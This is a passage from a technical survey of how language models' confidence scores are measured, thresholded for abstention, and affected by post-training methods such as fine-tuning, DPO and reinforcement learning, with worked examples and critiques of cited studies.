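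Their alternative starts from the *generalized risk*, which counts errors that get through as a share of all questions rather than of answered ones. When Qwen answered its most confident fifth of the English questions, its selective risk was 9.8% but its generalized risk was 2%. *AUGRC* is the area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage. It equals

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

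where acc is accuracy. To see why, pick a question at random and use its confidence as the threshold, then pick a second question at random. AUGRC is the probability that the second answer is wrong but still gets through. The first answer is right and the second wrong with probability acc · (1 − acc), and in that case the wrong one has the higher confidence with probability 1 − AUROC. Both are wrong with probability (1 − acc)², and then the second has the higher confidence half the time.

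For Model A the formula gives 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 + ½ × 0.4² = 0.20. For Model B the first term is zero, which leaves 0.08. Model C gets 0.10 and Model D 0.165, so AUGRC puts them in the right order. AUGRC always improves when accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays the same. Among ten answers, an error adds 0.095 if it is ranked first, and 0.01 less with each place down the ranking, to 0.005 in last place.

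The choice of measure affected which confidence scores ranked highest. Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores for image classifiers on six datasets, and the top three changed on five of those datasets when they replaced AURC with AUGRC. They did not test language models.

AURC is still useful when the coverage hasn't been chosen. Franc and colleagues describe it as the expected selective risk when coverage is picked at random, with every level equally likely. If a hospital will have a model answer a fixed share of questions but hasn't decided what share, AURC estimates how often the answers its doctors see will be wrong. Once the hospital has chosen the share, it needs only the selective risk at that coverage, and neither area is much use.

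### When is an answer worth giving?

Choosing a threshold requires some view of how bad an error is. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected score from giving it is p − (1 − p)L. This is above zero when

p > L / (1 + L)

The best threshold is therefore t = L/(1 + L). If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the system should answer when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. The threshold rises to 75% if a wrong answer loses 3 points and 90% if it loses 9. If there is no penalty for errors, t is 0 and even a wild guess is worth making. Some tests include the penalty in the question, and a later section covers how models respond to these open rubrics.

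Chow's rule is the same rule in different units. If the penalty is 1 for an error and ε for abstaining, the system should answer when the chance of an error is below ε, so the confidence threshold t is 1 − ε. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that builds t into the scores, so a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t.

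The rule compares t with the actual chance that an answer is right. Stated confidence can replace that chance only if it is calibrated well enough to fall on the same side of t. Suppose a user's threshold is 75%. If stated confidence is 99% on answers that are right 95% of the time, the user's decision is unaffected, because both numbers are above the threshold. But if it is 80% on answers that are right 60% of the time, the user will show answers that lose points on average.

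The ten questions show how calibration and ranking affect the score:

| | L = 1, t = 0.50 | L = 3, t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, threshold t | 2 | 0 |
| Model B, threshold t | 2 | −6 |
| Model B, threshold 0.97 | 6 | 6 |

With L = 3, Model A's confidence of 0.60 is below t, so it abstains on every question and scores 0. No other threshold could improve that score, because the only alternative is to answer everything and lose 6 points. Model B's confidence is at least 0.95 on every answer, so it answers all ten questions and loses 6 points. But a user who had seen which of Model B's answers were right could set the threshold at 0.97 and get 6 points.

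A calibrated score can be used with the rule as it stands, whereas a score that only ranks well needs labelled examples to set the threshold. A few may be enough. Plaut and colleagues, whose experiments the next section describes, set thresholds with 20 labelled questions. A user who only wants a certain coverage needs no labels. To answer a fifth of the questions, the user can collect scores on a sample and find the level that a fifth of them exceed. Finding out how many of those answers are wrong does require labels.

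In practice, people often set a target error rate instead of a penalty. Franc and colleagues proved that three problems have the same kind of solution: minimizing expected cost, maximizing coverage within a target selective risk, and minimizing selective risk at a target coverage. In each case, the best system answers the questions with the lowest chance of error, up to some cutoff, and chooses at random among ties at the cutoff if necessary. Any score that ranks the questions correctly by chance of error is enough to solve all three problems, which differ only in where the cutoff falls.

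A 10% target for selective risk can allow answers that are less than 90% likely to be right, because it limits the average error rate across all the answers shown. Suppose half of a model's answers have a 98% chance of being right and the other half have an 85% chance. Showing all of them gives an error rate of 8.5%, which meets the target. With a penalty of L = 9, however, the threshold t is 90%, so the system should withhold the answers with an 85% chance.

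Terven and colleagues applied the rule to trivia questions with Qwen3-14B. Their first filter asked the model whether its own answer was true, converted the result to a probability using 500 labelled questions, and showed the answer if that probability exceeded t. For the second filter, they trained a copy of the model on 8,000 labelled answers to tell right answers from wrong ones, then calibrated it on the same 500 questions. Across thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the trained filter showed 30.9% of the answers with an error rate of 14.5%, while the first showed 20.2% with an error rate of 23.0%. Both filters used the same calibration step, so most of the gain probably came from better ranking of right answers above wrong ones.

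### Scores that fail at strict targets

A user who can tolerate very few errors relies only on the highest-ranked answers, and a good AUROC doesn't guarantee that those answers are reliable. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia, biomedical and medical exam questions. One of their scores was *semantic entropy*, a variant of sample agreement that measures how widely ten answers to a question are spread over different meanings. If all ten agree, the entropy is zero, which corresponds to complete certainty.

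Sometimes all ten samples agreed on a wrong answer. These errors get the same confidence score as right answers with full agreement, so no threshold can separate them. Suppose all ten samples agree on 300 of 1,000 questions and 45 of those answers are wrong. No threshold can then bring selective risk below 15%. Answering only some of the 300 could lower it, but only by luck.

On the biomedical questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.811 for Ministral 8B, the highest of the seven methods compared. Yet Phillips and colleagues report that entropy-based scores reduced selective risk to 15% only when the model answered hardly any questions.

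They also measured how closely a user could hit a chosen error rate. They set thresholds on 150 labelled questions for targets between 5% and 30%, applied them to another 150 and averaged the gap between the target and the actual error rate. For Ministral on the biomedical questions, the average gap with semantic entropy was 7.1 percentage points. They then combined it with a *probe*, a simple classifier they had trained to predict from the model's internal state whether its answer would be right. This reduced the average gap to 6.1 points, a small improvement for a test with 150 questions, but AUROC fell slightly, to 0.791.

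The probe's effect varied a lot between models. Adding it to semantic entropy cut the average miss from 21.5 points to 5.7 for Gemma 3 4B on trivia, but raised it from 19.7 points to 38.9 for Qwen3-4B on the biomedical questions. The average miss is also an imperfect measure of safety, because it penalizes a system that makes fewer errors than the target as much as one that makes more. So the evidence that confident errors limit these scores is stronger than the evidence that a probe fixes the problem.

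### Thresholds with guarantees

Phillips and colleagues chose the loosest threshold whose observed error rate on the labelled questions met the target. But a threshold can meet the target by luck, and trying more thresholds makes it more likely that at least one will.

The usual remedy is to replace the observed error rate with a cautious upper estimate. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, start with a target error rate α and a small probability δ of missing it. They fix a list of K candidate thresholds before looking at the labels. For each one, they count the n labelled answers that would get through and the share r̂ of those that are wrong, and then compute an upper bound on the true error rate. The simpler of their two bounds, Hoeffding's, is

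r̂ + √( ln(K/δ) / 2n )

The final step is to choose the threshold with the highest coverage among those whose bound is at most α. If no threshold qualifies, the method reports that the target is unattainable. Each bound fails with probability at most δ/K, so the probability that any of the K bounds fails is at most δ. The true selective risk at the chosen threshold is therefore at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem applies to any confidence score, but with a poor score the model will answer few questions.

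The other bound, Clopper–Pearson, is calculated from the exact binomial distribution and needs much less data than Hoeffding. For a target of 10% and δ = 5%, with one candidate threshold and no observed errors, Clopper–Pearson needs 29 labelled answers above the threshold and Hoeffding needs 150. With 100 candidate thresholds, the figures rise to 73 and 381. *COIN* (2025), an earlier method for language models, also uses Clopper–Pearson.

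The pseudocode in Dong and Shinnou's paper takes its candidate thresholds from the observed scores and uses δ for each of them instead of δ/K. The proof doesn't cover that version, so implementations should follow the theorem.

Other methods guarantee different things, often under similar names. Conformal risk control limits the expected loss, averaged over all the labelled sets one might have drawn, so an unlucky set can still produce a threshold whose loss exceeds the target. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) also gives a guarantee about expected error, but it is asymptotic, meaning that it becomes accurate as the labelled set grows. Learn then Test corrects for testing many candidate thresholds and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability.

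The methods may also control different error rates. Terven and colleagues point out that conformal abstention limits the generalized risk, which is the probability that a question gets a wrong answer, and not the selective risk, which is the probability that an answer is wrong when the system gives one. If a system answers 20% of questions and gives wrong answers to 10% of all questions, its generalized risk is 10% and its selective risk is 50%. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats these as guarantees about different quantities and does not rank them by strength.

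*Conformal prediction* in its original form returns a set of possible answers rather than one answer or none. For multiple choice, Mariya used labelled questions to find the probabilities the model gave to the right options, and set a cutoff that about 90% of those options passed. On a new question, the set contained every option above the cutoff. In this field, "coverage" means the share of sets that contain the right answer, not the share of questions answered. Coverage was 90%, but when Qwen was unsure, the sets often contained the right answer because they included every option.

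If a model answers when the set has one option and abstains otherwise, the accuracy of its answers can fall below 90%. Qwen's one-option sets were right 83.8% of the time on the English questions and 70.8% on the Arabic ones. The 90% is an average over all sets, including those that contain every option. Those sets are always right, which makes up for the one-option sets that are wrong.

### When the questions change

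All these guarantees assume that the labelled questions and the future ones are *exchangeable*, which roughly means that they come from the same source and their order carries no information. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when this assumption fails. They used questions from ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions, and set thresholds with the Clopper–Pearson bound, which they call conformal risk control, for a target error rate of 10% and a δ of 5%.

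Even when the questions stayed the same, Qwen3-4B's error rate exceeded 10% in 11% of 500 random splits, about twice what δ allows. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small labelled set, but a small set should make the bound more conservative. The more likely causes are that they chose among 100 thresholds without dividing δ by 100, and that they counted any test half with more than 10% errors as a violation, even though the true error rate may have been below 10%.

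They then set the threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions and tested it on a mix in which half were hard. Violations rose to 47% for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama 3.1 8B. Here "hard" meant low model confidence, so the shift changed how many answers had each confidence level but not how often answers at a given level were right. A calibrated score would have stayed calibrated, and the rule t = L/(1 + L) would still have worked because it applies to each answer separately. A threshold for a target error rate depends on the whole mix of questions, so it fails when the mix gets harder.

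Qwen3-4B still had violations in 31% of trials when Salem and colleagues used a different model's confidence to decide which questions were hard. Setting a separate threshold for each difficulty level reduced this to 2%. A stricter method, which aims to control the error rate in every group at once, had no violations in 500 trials on the original mix of questions. However, Qwen3-4B then answered only 47.8% of the questions, compared with 84.9% under a single threshold.

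Changing the prompt can push the error rate above the target that a threshold was set to meet. When Salem and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for explicit reasoning steps, the old threshold gave an error rate of 20.3%, twice the target. Wording the prompt more formally had almost no effect, and the error rate was 7.8%. Setting a new threshold for the reasoning prompt brought errors down to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%.

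Calibrated probabilities can also become unreliable when the questions come from a new source. Terven and colleagues calibrated their filters on one set of trivia questions and applied them unchanged to another, NQ-Open. Their trained filter still beat the simpler one, but it scored below zero on average, so abstaining on every question would have been better. They note that Kamath and colleagues found in 2020 that a model's raw confidence can be unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of question, and that training a filter on some examples from outside the original set helped.

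A threshold set on a different test can also be too cautious. Llama 3.1 8B answered 28.8% of the ARC questions with a threshold set on MMLU-Pro, a harder test, and about 70% with one set on ARC itself. Qwen3-4B answered none with its MMLU-Pro threshold. For Llama, 25 labelled ARC questions were too few to certify any threshold, since the minimum is 29. With 50 it could answer 27.7% of the questions, with 100 it could answer 55.9%, and with 500 it could answer 70.4%.

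The new labels also have to be accurate. When Salem and colleagues corrupted 5% of the labels for Qwen3-4B, its coverage on ARC fell from 84.9% to 56.6%, and with 10% corrupted it fell to 8.5%. A right answer with a wrong label counts as an error, so with enough bad labels almost no threshold appears to meet a 10% error target.

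## What does training after pretraining do to calibration and discrimination?

Training after pretraining usually makes a language model overconfident, but its confidence still tends to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. It is less clear whether discrimination stays as good as it was before the training. Researchers have often measured calibration before and after a stage of training, but they have measured discrimination this way much less often, and those results vary with the kind of training and the confidence score.

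A *base model* is a language model that has only been pretrained. *Post-training* means all the later training stages, and *instruction tuning* is supervised fine-tuning on instructions and replies.

### Early results, 2022–2023

The base models that Kadavath and colleagues found to be well calibrated had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few worked examples. When the researchers replaced the last answer option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration got much worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

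They also ran what they called a quick experiment on models they had trained further with RLHF. These models' probabilities looked badly miscalibrated. They then changed the *temperature*, a number T that divides each option's raw score before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. With two options and T = 2.5, for example, 99% becomes 86%, 95% becomes 76% and 60% becomes 54%.

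The same temperature, T = 2.5, largely fixed calibration on three tests. This suggests that RLHF had mostly exaggerated the models' confidence. If it had raised confidence on some questions and lowered it on others regardless of accuracy, no single temperature could have brought the calibration curves back to the diagonal along their whole length. But the experiment measured calibration, not AUROC, and Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

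OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training. Calibration got worse, although OpenAI reports that post-training improved factuality. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report for the claim that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. But comparing the model before and after post-training can't show whether instruction tuning or RLHF made calibration worse.

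Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, measured ECE after each stage of training. They began with Pythia, a set of eight base models of different sizes. Larger models were better calibrated, even on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic subjects on which all eight scored barely above chance. The larger models answered hardly more of its questions correctly, but they were less confident.

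To study post-training, they tuned another base model, LLaMA 7B, on either Alpaca, a set of instructions and replies that an OpenAI model had generated, or OpenAssistant, a similar set that volunteers had written. They measured calibration on ordinary text, on facts from Wikipedia and on MMLU. Instruction tuning generally raised ECE, and longer training raised it further. Alpaca worsened calibration more than OpenAssistant did, which they attribute to Alpaca's more uniform examples. Adding RLHF to the Alpaca model did not raise ECE significantly.

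The evidence that RLHF did little harm is limited. Zhu and colleagues ran RLHF with LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. Their instruction-tuning results show that LoRA reduces the damage to calibration, so RLHF might have done more harm without it. The preference judgements also came from GPT-4 instead of people. The study measured only ECE, so it doesn't show how either stage affected the ranking.

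One way to avoid relying on overconfident probabilities is to ask the model to state its confidence. Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement among ten samples on trivia questions. Stated confidence had a lower ECE, at 0.024 versus 0.078 for GPT-4 and 0.071 versus 0.151 for Llama 2 70B Chat. But it was no better for choosing which answers to keep. The area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, where higher is better, was 0.937 for stated confidence and 0.950 for agreement with GPT-4, and 0.793 and 0.865 with Llama. Like AURC, this area also depends on accuracy, and the two methods sometimes give different answers, so the gap isn't purely a difference in ranking. Stated confidence was poorly calibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where GPT-4's ECE was 0.350.

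### Fourteen chat models, 2024

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, measured calibration and discrimination on the same answers. They tested 14 chat models, all now old, from seven families on five multiple-choice tests of science, common sense, academic knowledge, misconceptions and pronouns. They worded each question two ways and told the models to reply with just a letter. The confidence score was the maximum softmax probability at the token for that letter. The models gave about 600,000 responses.

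The researchers computed a separate AUROC for each model on every combination of test and wording, then averaged each model's ten results. This avoids the distortions of pooling easy and hard tests.

Most of the models were clearly overconfident, but their confidence still helped to identify errors. AUROC was significantly above chance in 99 of 100 combinations for the ten most accurate models, but in only 20 of 40 for the other four. Confidence was least useful for identifying errors on the pronoun test, WinoGrande, where AUROC averaged 0.579, although its questions were no harder to answer than those of the other tests. GPT-4 Turbo still reached 0.777 on it.

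More accurate models were also better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Accuracy correlated with AUROC (r = 0.83), but its correlation with calibration error was not statistically significant (r = −0.21). Plaut and colleagues conclude that discrimination will improve as models become more capable, but calibration will not.

The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. With 14 models, a 95% interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.54 to 0.94, so the link is very unlikely to be due to chance. The interval for the second runs from about −0.67 to 0.36, so the data can't rule out that better models were moderately better calibrated. These intervals treat the models as independent, although several come from the same family.

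Part of the link between accuracy and AUROC is probably unrelated to training. Falcon 7B, the weakest model, got 29.1% of the questions right, which is not far above chance. Most of its right answers were probably lucky guesses, and no confidence score can be used to distinguish those from its wrong guesses.

The researchers tested whether the ranking was useful by letting the models abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and an abstention scored 0. For each model, they picked the threshold that scored best on 20 labelled questions, then applied it to the rest. Thresholds picked on 20 questions did almost as well as those picked on half of the whole set, while those picked on ten did much worse. The table gives the results for seven of the models, in points per 100 questions.

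| | Accuracy | AUROC | Score when answering everything | Score with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 | −112.9 | −2.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 | −25.1 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 | −24.3 | 10.3 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 | 1.5 | 9.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 | 1.7 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 | 35.2 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 | 60.0 | 65.2 |

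SOLAR 10.7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo were almost equally accurate and scored 1.5 and 1.7 without abstention. With a threshold, SOLAR rose to 9.4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to 27.0, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's confidence ranked its answers much better.

Every model improved, but a model that never answers scores 0, so an improvement that ends below 0 is not evidence of a useful ranking. Falcon 7B gained 110 points by abstaining almost every time. Nine of the 14 models ended above both 0 and their own score for answering every question. The gains were smaller when a wrong answer lost only 1 point, with GPT-3.5 Turbo rising from 34.5 to 38.8 and GPT-4 Turbo from 73.3 to 73.6.

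Plaut and colleagues tested no base models, so they show that chat models discriminate, but not whether they do so as well as before post-training. GPT-4 Turbo's AUROC of 0.855, for example, would be a loss if its base model had 0.90 and a gain if its base model had 0.80. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning distorts a model's information about its own uncertainty without erasing it, but this conclusion combines their results with those of Kadavath and colleagues, who tested other models and measured the calibration of answer probabilities, not how well those probabilities rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

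### The same model before and after

Tian and colleagues measured the token probabilities of Llama 70B before and after RLHF, and found that both ECE and the area under the accuracy-coverage curve generally got worse. The area also shrinks when a model makes more errors, so this result doesn't prove that the confidence ranking got worse. But it is evidence against the idea that RLHF only changes the scale of the confidence scores.

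Newer comparisons also find that post-training worsens calibration. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU and found that the base model was well calibrated but several post-trained versions were significantly overconfident. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found significant overconfidence in a DPO-trained version of the same model.

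*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three stages of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. It scored confidence using the meaning of the model's answers rather than their exact wording. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues (2023) found that most of the harm to calibration came from instruction tuning. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the studies used different models, data and confidence scores, and DPO is a different method from RLHF. Together, though, they mean that miscalibration can't be attributed to any one stage in general.

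Another weakness of comparisons between base and chat models is that they usually change the prompt as well as the model. A chat model receives questions as messages from a user and replies as an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier work had tested instruction-tuned models only in this format, so the format might cause some of the miscalibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites some evidence for this: instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when a user supplies the same answer.

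### Three ways to continue training one model

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, measured calibration and discrimination before and after training. They trained three copies of the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B on the same data, one with supervised fine-tuning, one with DPO and one with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those with above-average rewards.

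The tests were four classification tasks, a set of school mathematics problems, and trivia questions with and without supporting documents. For classification, the confidence score was the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all permitted labels. For mathematics and trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was correct and divided the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The table shows averages over the seven tests.

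| | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning improved calibration a great deal and also improved discrimination. This seems to contradict the 2023 result, but Zhu and colleagues trained on general instructions, while Xie and colleagues trained on the same seven kinds of question they later tested. Some of those questions asked whether an answer was correct, so the supervised model had been trained to judge its own answers.

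The paper's abstract claims that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but the results mostly don't support this. Compared with the starting model, both methods lowered ECE, and GRPO left AUROC practically unchanged. Only the drop in DPO's AUROC, from 0.806 to 0.785, fits the claim. Both methods did end up far behind supervised fine-tuning, but that doesn't show that they made the starting model's confidence less reliable.

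That drop comes almost entirely from the mathematics problems, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629 after DPO. Without that test, the average is 0.812 for the starting model and 0.811 after DPO. The DPO model also ranked answers worse on a test of yes-or-no questions (0.761, down from 0.817) and better on a test of sentence completion (0.850, up from 0.809). So for this model, DPO improved the ranking on some tasks and worsened it on others.

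The body of the paper makes a more cautious claim than the abstract. It says that GRPO did not improve discrimination and attributes the lower ECE to higher accuracy. Higher accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the largest drops in ECE came on trivia without documents, where accuracy hardly changed with GRPO (54.2% to 54.4%) and fell to 53.3% with DPO. ECE there fell from 0.255 to 0.191 with GRPO and to 0.172 with DPO.

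According to Xie and colleagues, the starting model had also already been through reinforcement learning, since Qwen3's original training ended with GRPO. Their experiment therefore shows the effect of further training on a post-trained model. Any damage from the first round is already in the starting figures, and measuring it would require a base version of Qwen3-4B.

The starting model's confidence could rank answers but lacked a usable scale. On trivia without documents, its AUROC was 0.829, but its confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1. Confidence was below 0.1 for 25.0% of its answers and below 0.9 for 30.6%, so only 5.6% lay in between. Moving a threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 would hardly change which questions the model answered. After supervised fine-tuning, 1.6% of answers had confidence below 0.1 and 83.5% had confidence below 0.9, so a user could choose almost any coverage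 by moving the threshold.

Released models also vary a lot before further training. Xie and colleagues tested five, whose average AUROCs ranged from 0.749 to 0.810 and average ECEs from 0.111 to 0.256. On the sentence-completion test, GLM-4 9B had an ECE of 0.016 and Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.357. These figures show that models can differ much more in calibration than in discrimination, but they don't isolate the effect of the last stage of training, because the models differ in many other ways.

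### Confidence before and after reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and training can affect their confidence differently at the start and end of that reasoning. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. They used supervised fine-tuning to train the first copy to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, and reinforcement learning to reward the second for correct final answers. They trained the third by *on-policy distillation*, in which a model writes its own solutions and learns to match the probabilities a larger model assigns to the tokens in them.

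The confidence score measured how strongly the model's probabilities favoured a few tokens. The researchers computed it for the first token of the reply, before the reasoning began. They then collected many answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was correct. AUROC measured how well the early score ranked problems the model later solved above those it did not.

The test of confidence after the reasoning compared a majority vote over all the attempts at a problem with a vote over the 10% of attempts that had the highest average confidence. The table gives averages over four mathematics tests.

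| | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all attempts vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Reinforcement learning pushed the early AUROC well below chance. On all four tests, the trained model was more confident at the start of problems it would fail than at the start of problems it would solve. Li and colleagues describe this as weak calibration, but post-training changed how the model's confidence ranked the problems, not just the scale of that confidence.

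Reversing the early score would give an AUROC of 0.680, higher than the distilled model's 0.644, but a user would need labelled problems to find out that the score needed reversing. The early score may also contain little information about the answer, since it depends only on how predictable the first token of the reply is.

After the reasoning, the same model had the most useful confidence of the four. Voting among its most confident attempts raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. Much of this gain came from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, two math competition sets with only 30 problems each. On the largest test, with 500 problems, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.7%.

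The same filter lowered accuracy for the supervised and distilled models. Fewer votes make a majority less reliable even if the discarded attempts are no worse than the rest, so the drop alone doesn't show that confidence ranked the attempts badly. Li and colleagues found more direct evidence for the distilled model: its confidence was informative early in the reasoning, but later on wrong attempts could have higher confidence than right ones. The reinforcement-learning model's confidence, by contrast, became informative only once the model had committed to an approach.

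Supervised fine-tuning gave the best confidence signal during reasoning. Cutting off the supervised model's low-confidence attempts early, keeping only 30% of the tokens, raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 18.8% to 26.9%. Each of the three methods was therefore best at one point in the process, so a single AUROC for a reasoning model is hard to interpret unless we know when confidence was measured.

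Because the early score compares different problems and the vote compares attempts at the same problem, the two results for reinforcement learning are compatible.

### Fine-tuning on a single task

Developers often fine-tune a released model for one job, which can also reorder its confidence scores. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned six models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, on English-to-Afrikaans translation, questions about a passage and school mathematics. For each model and task, the researchers computed 12 confidence scores from token probabilities or from agreement between outputs, giving 216 combinations of model, task and score.

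The *prediction–rejection ratio* (PRR), which the paper uses to measure what it calls calibration, depends on how the confidence score ranks outputs. The researchers discard outputs, starting with the least confident, and track the average quality of those that remain. A PRR of 1 means the confidence score orders the outputs as well as their true quality would, 0 means it does no better than discarding at random, and a negative value means it does worse.

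After fine-tuning, PRR fell in 112 of the 216 combinations (43 of the falls were statistically significant) and rose in 104 (47 of the rises were). The paper concludes that fine-tuning can make a ranking substantially better or worse, and that nobody can predict from the original model which will happen.

The nearly even split may be partly an artefact, because some of the scores appear to measure uncertainty instead of confidence. Token entropy, for example, is high when a model is uncertain, so researchers have to reverse it before using it as a confidence score. In the paper's results, PRR changes by almost the same amount with token entropy as with token probability, but in the opposite direction. For the model BART on the passage questions, PRR rose by 0.626 with token probability and fell by 0.638 with token entropy. On mathematics, it fell by 0.467 with token probability and rose by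 0.467 with token entropy. If the researchers did not reverse the entropy scores, they counted many changes twice, once as an improvement and once as a deterioration.

Token probability avoids this problem because it rises with confidence. Its PRR improved in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, including all six models on the passage questions, but it fell for four of the six models on mathematics. The direction of the change therefore seems to depend on the task more than the even split suggests.

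The starting point also matters because some of the models were not really attempting the task before fine-tuning, so their confidence scores had little to rank. Between the end of the first pass through the data and the end of training, PRR fell in 110 combinations, but only two of the falls were significant. Much of the large change seems to happen while a model is first learning the task.

The researchers also checked how a ranking goes wrong. After another pass through the data, two outputs that the model's confidence had ranked correctly can be ranked incorrectly, because either their confidences or their quality levels have switched order. When token probability was the confidence measure, switched confidences were the more common cause in 10 of the 18 combinations. For some models and tasks, nearly all of these switches involved a change in confidence with no change in output quality.

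A last test used questions from TruthfulQA with right and wrong answers, so the researchers could report AUROC. They counted 35 of 72 cases as worse, but the reversed scores affect this total as well. For Qwen2.5 14B, AUROC fell from 0.687 to 0.553 with token probability and rose from 0.317 to 0.461 with token entropy. They counted the second change as an improvement, although both AUROCs moved towards 0.5, which means both measures became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

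## Why can preference training keep the ranking and lose the scale?

Next-token training penalizes a model for miscalibrated probabilities, whereas preference training can raise its confidence on almost every question. If questions with higher starting confidence always end with higher final confidence, their order doesn't change, so discrimination stays the same even as calibration gets worse. Real training may or may not meet that condition.

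### Why next-token training favours calibration

Next-token training penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual text. The average penalty over the training text is the *cross-entropy loss*. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a short argument that this loss cannot be at a minimum while a simple kind of miscalibration remains.

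Take a group of texts, T. Kalai and colleagues use all the texts to which the model gives more than a certain probability. Let p̂(T) be the total probability the model gives to the group, and p(T) the group's actual share of the text. Now multiply the model's probability for every text in the group by a factor s, and rescale all its probabilities so that they still add up to 1. The loss changes by

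ln(1 − p̂(T) + s·p̂(T)) − p(T)·ln s

At s = 1, where nothing has changed, the slope of this expression is p̂(T) − p(T). If the model gives the group too much probability, the slope is positive and a slightly smaller s lowers the loss; if it gives too little, a slightly larger s does. A small change in s fails to lower the loss only when p̂(T) = p(T).

For example, suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.70 to a group that makes up 0.60 of the text. Multiplying the odds by 0.64 lowers the probability to 0.60 and cuts the loss from 0.696 to 0.673. If the model could learn such a simple correction but hasn't, its training isn't finished.

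Kalai and colleagues note that their gap is a weaker measure than ECE because it compares the two numbers at a single threshold. A model that gave every possible text the same probability would have no gap. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* proves a version that covers the whole confidence scale and measures confidence by agreement among sampled answers. It considers corrections such as lowering the probability of every wording of the top answer whenever confidence in that answer is 70%. A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind, at any confidence level, would lower its loss.

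That theorem doesn't show that pretraining produces a calibrated model. The researchers also assume that training finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn, and a correction is easy only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give each answer. Their experiments fit this. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with fewer than a billion parameters. Even without preference training, base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step on school mathematics: the most common of 50 sampled answers was almost always right, but its share of the samples was well below 100%.

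Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the same loss, so the argument applies to it too, but only for questions like those in its training data. This may be why fine-tuning improved calibration in Xie and colleagues' experiments but not in Zhu and colleagues'.

### What a reward does to the probabilities

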